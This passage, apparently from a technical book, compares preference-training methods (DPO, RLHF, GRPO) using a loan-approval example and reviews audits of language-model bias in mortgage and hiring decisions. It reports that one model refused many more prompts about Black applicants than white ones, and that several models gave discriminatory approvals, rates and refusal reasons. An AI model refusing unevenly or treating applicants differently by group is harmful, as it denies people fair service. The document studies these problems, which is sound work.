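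In other cases, training barely changes a model's biases. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference methods, mostly on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Before and after training, they gave the model tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and measured which personality traits and jobs it associated with the writers. None of the methods changed the overall pattern significantly. Training for three passes through the data instead of one made little difference, and the associations were even harder to shift when the model had been fine-tuned first.

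The formula may explain this. If the labels contain no consistent preference about dialect, they contribute odds close to 1, and the reference model's bias remains. Ferrara and colleagues' labels did contain a consistent preference about names, and DPO amplified it.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Post-training is the stage that includes SFT and preference training. Each model made hiring decisions about candidates with stated qualifications and demographic details. Post-training increased the models' preference for female candidates by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and their penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

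It also increased the weight the models gave to qualifications, by 235% to 352%. Some of the wider gaps may come from models responding more strongly to everything in a candidate's profile. This would fit the formula, in which a small β magnifies every difference the labels support. But it can't fully explain the gaps, because the effects of sex and race grew more than the weight on any qualification, and the effect of disability grew less. Developers had trained these models for general use, not on an employer's hiring records, so the biases did not come from copying one firm's past decisions.

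## How reinforcement learning and direct methods differ in results

If training reaches its exact optimum, RLHF and DPO give the lender the same policy, with the same gap between its two groups. Real training rarely reaches that optimum, and in experiments one method often produces a better model than the other. RLHF fits a reward model and uses it to score the policy's new responses, while DPO learns directly from stored pairs. Only RLHF produces a separate reward model that a developer can examine before the policy learns from it.

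### Memory, cost and fresh responses

DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Lambert points out that a developer can calculate the reference model's probabilities before training starts, which halves peak memory.

RLHF with PPO uses four models, which are the policy, a reference model, a reward model and a critic that predicts how much reward to expect. The policy learns from the difference between each response's reward and the critic's prediction. If each model has 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the weights alone take up 64 gigabytes. DPO uses only the policy and the reference model, so its weights take up 32 gigabytes, or 16 if the reference probabilities are calculated in advance.

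Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, works without a critic. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs are −0.58. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. Writing all these responses takes about 60% of training time, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

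The setting β is also easier to control in DPO than in reinforcement learning. Lambert explains that DPO moves toward the exact solution for the chosen β, while each reinforcement learning step depends on the latest batch of responses.

### Checking the reward before training on it

With a separate reward model, a lender could change only the applicant's group or postcode in a loan file and compare how much higher "Approve" scores than "Reject" each time. For the archive with two groups of applicants, this gap would differ by 0.81 points between otherwise identical files. The lender would find the problem before training any policy on the reward model.

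DPO's implicit reward depends on the trained policy, so the lender can calculate it only after training. This hardly matters for one-word decisions, because DPO is then a form of logistic regression, and the lender can first fit and examine an ordinary logistic regression on the same archive. For credit memos, the lender could train a reward model on the pairs just to inspect it, but would lose some of DPO's simplicity.

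In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) built a small reward model that scores text for social bias. Before using it, they compared its scores for 1,000 pieces of text with ratings from Perspective, an automated tool that detects abusive comments. The correlation was 0.47, against 0.38 for the best of five existing models. Two of the five had negative correlations, so they tended to rank the text in the opposite order to Perspective. The test was useful for rejecting bad reward models, but a correlation of 0.47 with another automated tool is modest evidence that the new model is good.

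### A condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, offer a proof that the two methods pursue the same objective only if the reference model doesn't disagree too strongly with the recorded preferences. For any model π, let

δ(π) = log π(chosen | x) − log π(rejected | x)

This is positive when the model favours the chosen response. If the chosen response's true reward is higher by Δr, the best RLHF policy satisfies

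δ(π*) = δ(π_ref) + Δr/β

Theorem 3.5 in their paper gives the condition for equivalence, which must hold for every pair:

δ(π_ref) > −Δr/β

If the condition fails, the penalty for drift outweighs the reward. δ(π*) is then zero or negative, so the best RLHF policy doesn't favour the response that people preferred. But the DPO loss for the pair keeps falling as δ(π) rises. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO pushes δ(π) towards infinity, while RLHF leaves it at or below zero.

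#### Testing the condition on the lender

Suppose the reference model approves only 20% of group A, so δ(π_ref) for "Approve" over "Reject" is −1.39. The officers approved 60% of the group, so Δr is about 0.41. With β = 0.5, Δr/β is 0.81 and the condition fails. The best RLHF policy has log-odds of −1.39 + 0.81 = −0.58, so it approves 36% of group A.

DPO's average loss over the whole group is smallest when u = β[δ(π) − δ(π_ref)] is 0.41, which again gives log-odds of −0.58 and an approval rate of 36%. The two optima are the same even though the condition fails. DPO does not push approval towards certainty because the officers refused 40% of the files.

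More generally, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single best policy for any given set of preference probabilities, sampling distribution and reference model. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not their condition does. They object that DPO pushes each pair apart without limit, but this is true only when the data contain no opposing choices.

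#### What remains with finite data

When each file has only one decision, a model trained with DPO that can tell every file apart could keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of each recorded decision. DPO has this weakness whether or not the condition holds. If the reference model approves half of group A, the condition holds for approvals and the best RLHF policy approves 69% of the group. DPO would still push the approval probability towards 100% for any approved file the model had memorised.

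A reward model can overfit in the same way, because its loss on a single approval also keeps falling as the score for "Approve" rises further above the score for "Reject". Yang and colleagues compare DPO trained on recorded choices with RLHF trained on the true reward, which no developer has. In practice, RLHF has the advantage that a developer can test the reward model on held-out decisions before using it to train the policy.

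Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's updates become too weak to overcome a bad reference model, because the weight on each update, σ(−u), shrinks as the policy moves towards the chosen response. With β = 0.1, the weight for a one-word decision falls only from 0.5 to 0.47 as the model goes from approving 20% of files to approving half. It can fall much further for long responses. In the researchers' data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, δ(π_ref) had a standard deviation of about 47. If a pair starts at −47, the weight falls to about 0.009 by the time the model assigns both responses equal probability, so training could easily stall.

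In the same data, 45.5% of pairs violated the condition at β = 0.1. However, the average Δr/β was only 0.20, which implies a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would then pick the better response just 50.5% of the time. The reward scores were probably on a different scale, which would inflate the number of violations. Differences in length may also explain many of the negative values of δ(π_ref), since longer responses are less probable.

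To test the effect of a bad reference model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of their data. They then trained it on the remaining pairs with DPO or with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the loss so that the policy favours the chosen response. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0, while CPO scored 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3. This is good evidence that CPO performs better than DPO when the reference model is poor, but the experiment doesn't show whether RLHF would too, because it didn't include RLHF.

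CPO could also be a bad choice for a biased archive. Suppose the reference model approves 80% of each group and β is 0.5. The best policy under RLHF or DPO then approves 64% of group B, although the officers refused most of that group. That policy violates Yang and colleagues' condition, but the reference model's influence keeps it from refusing more applicants who would have repaid. CPO would move the policy back towards the officers' refusals. Yang and colleagues warn that following preference data more closely may amplify its biases, and note that DPO and RLHF raise the same concern.

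#### Which method needs more data

Even when two methods share an optimum, one may need more examples to get close to it. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) construct a case where the true reward is sparse, meaning only a few features determine it, and RLHF needs significantly fewer examples than DPO. They also show that RLHF, DPO or a version of DPO that keeps collecting new responses can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is too simple to represent the truth. A lender can't easily tell in advance which case applies.

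### Experiments with stored and fresh responses

Studies from 2024 mostly compared DPO on stored pairs with PPO on fresh responses. In Lambert's summary, DPO came out "a hair behind", and the starting model and the data matter far more than the algorithm. But these comparisons change both the loss and the source of the responses, so they can't show which caused the difference.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta separated the two. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with GRPO and with three versions of DPO. Offline DPO used responses the model wrote before training. Online DPO used new responses from the current model at every step. Semi-online DPO used responses from a copy of the model that was updated only every few steps. A program checked the answers to math problems, and a reward model scored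 the chatbot answers.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh responses removed most of DPO's disadvantage. Online DPO and GRPO were about equal, with online DPO slightly ahead on two benchmarks and GRPO slightly ahead on the third. For mathematics, the responses didn't have to be very fresh, and updating the model that wrote them every 100 steps gave a score of 58.9. On the chatbot task, the same interval made training too unstable.

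DPO had more general problems with stability. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training suddenly diverge, and they reduced this by changing a setting in the optimiser. When they trained on mathematics without updating the reference model, online DPO's responses could become extremely short and less accurate.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison at Google, fits the same pattern. It covered 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using models with 2 billion parameters. DPO was among the best, along with GRPO and REINFORCE, a much older reinforcement learning algorithm, but PPO was not. The version of DPO tested collected new preferences during training, so its success is weak evidence of how DPO would perform on an old archive. The judge that compared the models' answers was also only about 70% accurate.

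#### When reinforcement learning has little advantage

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared algorithms using the same code, Qwen 2.5 models and grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. DPO trained on stored pairs, and GRPO trained on fresh responses. The table gives accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. MATH contains harder competition problems, and the last column is the average of three general reasoning tests.

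| Training | GSM8K | MATH | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 27.0% | 59.1% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% | 59.2% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% | 59.5% |

GRPO led DPO by 8.9 points on the kind of problem used in training, but had almost no lead on other kinds. Li suggests that the choice of algorithm matters most when the test rewards answers in a particular format. GRPO took about six times as long as SFT. On a smaller, half-billion-parameter model, GRPO used 46 times as much compute as the offline methods and scored slightly lower than DPO (32.5% compared with 34.0%).

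The details of the reinforcement learning algorithm mattered more than the choice between GRPO and DPO. The smaller model scored 19.6% before training, and 19.9% and 0.15% after training with two other GRPO variants. Li also tested 20 losses in the DPO family, with five runs each, and none beat ordinary DPO by a statistically significant margin.

Results from small models don't reliably predict results from large ones. SFT beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion DPO scored 83.9% and SFT 76.4%. Li did not test reinforcement learning at 7 billion, so GRPO's lead might grow, shrink or reverse at that size.

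#### A comparison on social bias

Reddy and colleagues used their reward model to train Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less biased text. They compared GRPO with PPO and a variant of DPO on the BOLD and BBQ benchmarks. BOLD measures the toxicity of text about different social groups, so a lower score is better. BBQ contains questions that can't be answered from the given information, and the score is how often the model responds that the information is insufficient instead of guessing from a stereotype.

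| Training | BOLD toxicity | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0293 | 27.5% |
| DPO variant | 0.0222 | 28.2% |
| PPO | 0.0268 | 30.0% |
| GRPO | 0.0140 | 31.2% |
| GRPO with a different reward model | 0.0219 | 31.0% |

GRPO did best, but the last row suggests that much of its advantage on BOLD came from the reward model. With a different reward model, GRPO's toxicity score was almost the same as the DPO variant's. The comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm, because the DPO variant used neither reward model and learned from prepared pairs of good and bad responses.

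The BBQ results are weak for every method. Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. Reddy and colleagues had also taken some of the reward model's training sentences from BBQ. When they repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, every method worsened the model's BBQ score.

### Reinforcement learning from a yes or no

Reinforcement learning can use a yes-or-no outcome directly as its reward, as Cheng and colleagues did for their mortgage model.

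If the lender with two groups gave a reward of 1 for matching the officers' decision, approving an applicant from group A would earn 0.6 on average and rejecting one would earn 0.4. The difference of 0.2 is smaller than the 0.41 that a Bradley-Terry reward model would give. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that approves half of each group, the best policy approves 88% of group A and 12% of group B, compared with 98% and 2% under DPO. If the developer removes the penalty for drifting from the reference model, as Li did for GRPO, the best policy approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

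#### How Cursor learns from accepted suggestions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on yes-or-no judgements of its model's own output. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. They illustrate the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

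0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor doesn't need a separate model to predict acceptance.

The training uses the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction that raises the expected reward:

E[reward × ∇ log π(action | situation)]

The average must be over actions taken by the current policy. After each update, the old records come from a different policy, so Cursor releases the new version to users and collects fresh data. In 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Stale data may partly explain why PPO was unstable when Ethayarajh and colleagues tried it on recorded responses.

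The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from showing them fewer suggestions they didn't want.

Even this apparently clean signal depends on how the developer defines rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This version therefore records a rejection when a programmer spends eleven seconds reading a good suggestion.

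A lender could copy the design by rewarding repayment, penalising default and giving zero for a refusal. But it would wait months or years for each result, and would never get one for a refused applicant. Cursor also gets no result when its model shows no suggestion, but an extra unwanted suggestion only distracts a programmer for a moment, while an extra bad loan loses the lender money.

### How GRPO resembles DPO

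With yes-or-no rewards, GRPO's updates have almost the same form as DPO's. Suppose that out of K responses to a prompt, m earn a reward of 1 and n earn 0. Their advantages are √(n/m) and −√(m/n). Let s⁺ be the average of ∇ log π over the successful responses and s⁻ the average over the failures. Multiplying each response's ∇ log π by its advantage and averaging over the group gives

(√(mn) / K) · (s⁺ − s⁻)

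*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives this result and compares it with DPO, whose update is also a positive weight multiplied by the difference between a good response and a bad one. The derivation leaves out clipping, which GRPO normally uses to limit the size of its updates.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, increased the resemblance by using only two responses per prompt. They report that this performed as well as using 16 and reduced training time by over 70%.

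A pair of responses gives no signal if both succeed or both fail. When 10% of responses succeed, only 18% of pairs contain one success and one failure, while 81% of groups of 16 contain both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore recommends pairs mainly for tasks with a success rate of 30% to 70%.

GRPO also did badly with groups of two responses in Reddy and colleagues' experiment, where its toxicity score was 0.0243, compared with 0.0140 for groups of four. The reward was a graded score instead of a yes or no. With only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same pair of advantages whether one response is slightly better or much better.

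I don't think GRPO's lead over DPO on GSM8K contradicts Wu and colleagues, though Li considers it a partial contradiction. Wu and colleagues' mathematical comparison assumes both methods update on the same responses, but Li's DPO runs used stored responses rather than fresh ones like GRPO's. Lanchantin and colleagues gave both methods fresh responses and found similar results, as we would expect from the mathematics.

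The formula also implies that if a lender's reference model is too harsh, GRPO will rarely learn from some of the files the officers approved. Suppose the officers approved a certain kind of file, but the model approves it only 1% of the time. About 4% of groups of four sampled answers will include an "Approve". In the other 96%, every answer is "Reject", so all the rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from the file. DPO learns from the file every time, because the stored pair always contains both answers.

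### What fresh responses can correct

Fresh responses help when training has changed the policy in ways the stored data don't cover. For example, a model that writes credit memos might start inventing details about applicants' incomes. If no stored memo contains that mistake, DPO has no example to learn from, but a reward model or a rater can give the new memos low scores. Fresh responses can also reveal when a model shifts probability to answers nobody labelled. Lambert suggests this shift as one possible reason that online methods do better than DPO.

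New answers sampled during reinforcement learning can't correct a reward learned from biased decisions. A reward model that favours group A will keep favouring it, however many new answers it scores. For one-word decisions, sampling produces nothing new, because the reward model already has a score for both possible answers.

Better optimisation can make a flawed reward more harmful. The reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used for chatbot answers gave higher scores to longer ones, and responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. That training improved the policy on what the reward model measured, but lowered its score on Math500, which the reward model did not measure, from 47.4 to 35.0.

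To correct the bias, the lender needs information that the old decisions don't contain. New raters could provide it, though they may have biases of their own. The lender could also make loans to people the officers would have refused and see whether they repay, much as the exploring algorithm learned from interviews with unfamiliar kinds of applicants.

| Method | Data needed | Where bias enters | Where to inspect it | Cost |
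|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | Preference pairs | Labels and reference model | Labels before training; implicit reward afterwards | Low |
| KTO or BCO | Single responses marked good or bad | Labels, weights (KTO) and reference model | Labels before training; implicit reward afterwards | Low |
| Online DPO | Prompts, plus a judge or reward model | Judge or reward model, and reference model | Judge or reward model before training | Higher, because the policy keeps writing responses |
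| RLHF with PPO or GRPO | Comparisons for the reward model, then prompts | Comparisons, reward model and reference model | Reward model before training | High, especially for PPO with its critic |
| Reinforcement learning on direct yes-or-no feedback | A verdict on each new output | Users' or officials' verdicts, and missing verdicts on outputs nobody saw | Verdicts for each group as they arrive | No reward model, but constant data collection |

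## How language models treat loan and job applicants

Most of the language models that researchers have audited for bias in lending and hiring were not trained on a lender's or employer's records. The audits therefore show which preferences the reference model has before such training, not what the training does. Those preferences matter because they combine with the ones in the records.

A typical audit works like Collier's test at St George's. Researchers give a model two applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's group, such as a name, and compare the decisions.

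### Mortgage applications that state the applicant's race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, started with 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge.

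GPT-4 Turbo approved Black loan applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were larger for applicants with low credit scores.

To put the approval gap in context, the researchers compared it with the effect of credit scores. Raising the score by 61 points increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so a Black applicant would need about

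(8.5 / 4.3) × 61 ≈ 120

extra points to have the same chance as a white applicant. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), gives this figure in its introduction, where the 2025 version gives 52 points. The result for GPT-4 Turbo hasn't changed. The lower figure is the average for eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

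A large credit-score equivalent can also mean that credit scores have little effect on a model's decisions. GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates depended much more on the score than its approvals did, and the gap in interest rates is equivalent to only about 30 points. The approval gap of 8.5 percentage points is therefore easier to interpret than its equivalent of 120 credit-score points.

All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but their approval rates varied. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved at least 99% of applications, so their approval rates could barely differ by race. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. When it did answer, its approval rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants.

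Differences in repayment don't seem to justify the higher rates. In a separate sample of 1,000 loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. GPT-4 Turbo still suggested higher rates for Black borrowers when the prompt stated their race, after Bowen and colleagues adjusted for credit risk. However, the sample includes only loans that lenders had approved, so the repayment records are selective labels.

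### Names, universities and neighbourhoods

A real lender is unlikely to include race in the prompt, so researchers have also tested indirect clues to race. When Bowen and colleagues signalled race only through names, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell to 1.3 points and its interest-rate gap to 10 basis points. When they named a city instead, applicants from the city with the largest Black share of residents in their state got rates 6 basis points higher than applicants from the city with the smallest share. The difference in approvals between these cities was not statistically significant.

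*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five open models on 197 simulated applicants. The table shows how many basis points more each model charged Black applicants. For the last column, the prompt replaced the applicant's race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where almost all students belong to the Mormon church. That comparison also changes the applicant's likely religion.

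| Model | Race and credit score only | Race and full application | University and full application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

More financial detail reduced the gap for some models and increased it for others. Command R strongly favoured Black applicants when given only a credit score, but charged them more when given the full application. Cook and Kazinnik compare these figures with earlier research on human lenders, which found a gap of 6.5 basis points after accounting for similar financial details. Four of the five models exceeded that gap when given the applicant's race and full application.

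Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found the largest gaps in *Hidden in the Reasons*, an audit of neighbourhoods that used 8,373 real applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They copied each application and, in the copy, replaced the area's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region. The two areas had similar but not identical incomes, so income may explain a little of the difference.

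On average, Llama 3.1 8B refused the original applications 12.0 percentage points more often than the copies. For Hispanic areas in New York, the gap was 20.6 points. The average gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B.

Mistral's decisions were nearly even, but the reasons it gave differed. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason, which an applicant can't fix or dispute, for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority areas in several states, although the prompts contained no credit history. A lender that wants a model to write credit memos therefore needs to audit the memos as well as the decisions.

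The size of these gaps may partly reflect the choice of applications. Real lenders had refused all of them, and Bowen and colleagues found larger racial gaps among riskier loans. The prompts also left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood.

### Telling a model to be fair

Bowen and colleagues found that adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and reduced its interest-rate gap from 35 basis points to 14. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

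Cook and Kazinnik warn that such prompts may mask a bias without removing it. In their tests, small changes to the prompt could reverse the gap. When Mistral was given only race and a credit score, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more if the prompt described it as a white loan officer, and 37 less if the prompt described it as a Black one. Cook and Kazinnik prefer to adjust the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. This reduced the gap by about a third on average and by up to 70%.

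Bowen and colleagues' one-sentence instruction produced a larger reduction than that average, but on a different model. The disagreement is about whether an instruction that works in one test will still work when the model or the rest of the prompt changes. Agarwal and colleagues found evidence that it may not. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused applications from minority areas.

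| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told it is a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama fine-tuned for finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A more general instruction to be fair and follow the law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. Under that instruction, Qwen also gave fewer specific reasons for refusing applications from minority areas and cited "Other" more often.

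Agarwal and colleagues put their instructions in a system message and used a different chat format from the one the models had learned, which may have weakened the instructions' effect. Their models were also small. The results don't show that instructions are useless, but a lender would have to test any instruction on its own model and files.

### Equal approvals and hidden information

A model can also make even-handed decisions while distinguishing between groups internally. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of made-up mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name.

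Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the model's activations for the two sets of names. The average difference grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one. It was much smaller when both names came from the same racial group, so different words alone didn't explain it. The researchers also showed that this hidden information about race could affect decisions if someone altered the model's activations, its prompt or a small part of its parameters.

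The researchers searched for changes that would produce bias, so their experiments don't show what ordinary training on a loan archive would do. But the results give a lender a reason to repeat its audit after fine-tuning, even if the original model passed.

### Job applicants

A study of human employers provides a benchmark for hiring audits of language models. The economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found that applicants with typically white names were 1.6 percentage points more likely to hear back. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this design for fourteen language models. Each model decided whether to invite each candidate in 24,024 pairs to a phone screen for a real entry-level job.

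OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the thirteen newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Seven of the nine gaps remain significant under a stricter test that accounts for the number of models.

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

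Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed a bias learned from web text and later moved models towards neutrality. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared models before and after post-training and found that it increased the preference for Black and female candidates, which supports the first part. But a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about a whole generation. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had models write acceptance or rejection emails and often found a preference for white over Hispanic applicants, though the pattern changed with the wording of the prompt.

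A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) found little average discrimination against minority groups, but the model weighted the same signs of ability differently depending on the candidate's group.

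#### Newer models and random variation

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 CVs. Adding a gender, ethnicity or region of origin had no statistically significant effect on either model's average scores or rankings.

However, the models' shortlists often changed between identical runs. When the researchers ran the same CVs seven times, about 30% of Luna's usual top five candidates and 18% of Sol's dropped out of the shortlist in each run, on average. Random variation this large can hide a small bias.

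Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text and gives almost the same scores each time. Its scores showed several statistically significant group differences, but the largest was only 0.37 points on a 100-point scale. Luna's estimated differences were about as small, so the main concern for an individual applicant may be random variation between runs.

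#### The wording of the job advert

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) varied both the job advert and the candidate. Six small open models played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate. The prompt stated the candidate's race. Each advert had one version that welcomed applicants from under-represented groups and another that used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". In a second experiment, the models played a job seeker and rated their interest in the job.

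| Role and advert | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, inclusive advert | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 |
| Recruiter, "cultural fit" advert | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 |
| Job seeker, inclusive advert | 8.11 | 8.48 | 8.52 | 8.43 |
| Job seeker, "cultural fit" advert | 7.42 | 6.88 | 7.27 | 7.35 |

Recruiter scores fell furthest for non-white candidates under the "cultural fit" wording, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty for these candidates. But non-white candidates started with much higher scores, and white candidates had the lowest recruiter score under both adverts. The order reversed only when the models played job seekers. When playing recruiters, the models also judged whether the job suited the candidate, so a lower score may partly reflect doubt about the employer.

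The wording of job adverts also affected the gender gap in recruiter scores. When adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women scored 6.72 on average and men 6.85. When they used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women scored 7.53 and men 7.11.

### Why the audits disagree

Differences between models explain only some of the conflicting results, because Llama 3.1 8B appears in four of the audits and behaves differently in each.

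| Audit | Sign of the applicant's group | Decision | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Kazinnik | Stated race, with full application | Mortgage interest rate | 5 basis points higher for Black applicants |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Minority share of the area | Mortgage approval | 12.0 points more refusals in minority areas |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Name | Mortgage approval | No significant gap |
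| Gao and colleagues | Name | Invitation to a phone screen | 3.0 points in favour of Black names |

The task probably matters, since names made no significant difference to mortgage approvals but did affect hiring. How the application indicates the applicant's group probably matters too. Post-training may have taught the model to treat people with different names alike without teaching it to disregard a neighbourhood's minority share. The model may also treat that share as evidence of the property's value. In Agarwal and colleagues' audit, Llama cited collateral more often for minority areas in 13 of 15 combinations of state and group, although the loan was the same fraction of the property's value in both versions of the application.

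The prompts and formats also differed, so these four results don't identify a cause. They do show that a lender can't rely on a published audit to predict how a model will treat the lender's own applicants. For example, if the lender's files state the minority share of each applicant's neighbourhood, an audit that changes only names could miss the largest gap.

### Models that learn from real records

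No known experiment has tuned a language model on real approve-or-reject decisions and then measured the gap between groups. Cheng and colleagues tuned a mortgage model on such decisions but did not measure the gap.

In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States, with two to eight past cases and their outcomes in the prompt. These examples, which included equal numbers of men and women, improved F1 scores by 4.9% to 59.6%, but their effect on the gender gap varied considerably between datasets. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so this experiment can't show whether training with DPO or KTO would widen a gap. Azime and colleagues also cite work on credit scoring by Feng and colleagues (2023), which may come closer to testing that.

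Writing each record as sentences instead of a list of fields sometimes improved accuracy but increased the gender gap. Without examples, and with records in the default format, none of the ten models beat an ordinary logistic regression.

Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, used feedback from a hiring platform to tune a model meant to reduce bias in job descriptions. The model did not accept or reject applicants.

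*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning a model on insurance records at scale. Researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on data from about 2 million car warranty claims. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference optimisation, training the model to predict the repair from the customer's complaint and a technician's diagnosis.

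In a test on 200 claims, human judges rated 81.5% of the tuned model's answers as a strong or perfect match with the recorded repair. The rate for the best untuned model was 64.4%, counting only its usable answers. Mo and colleagues explain that fine-tuning brings the model's predictions closer to the frequencies in the company's records, which is also why supervised fine-tuning on loan decisions copies a gap between groups.

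The system recommends repairs and doesn't approve or reject claims. Its main evaluation covers format, usability and accuracy, but doesn't compare groups of customers. As with the test at St George's, the accuracy score couldn't reveal unequal treatment, because it measures agreement with the record.

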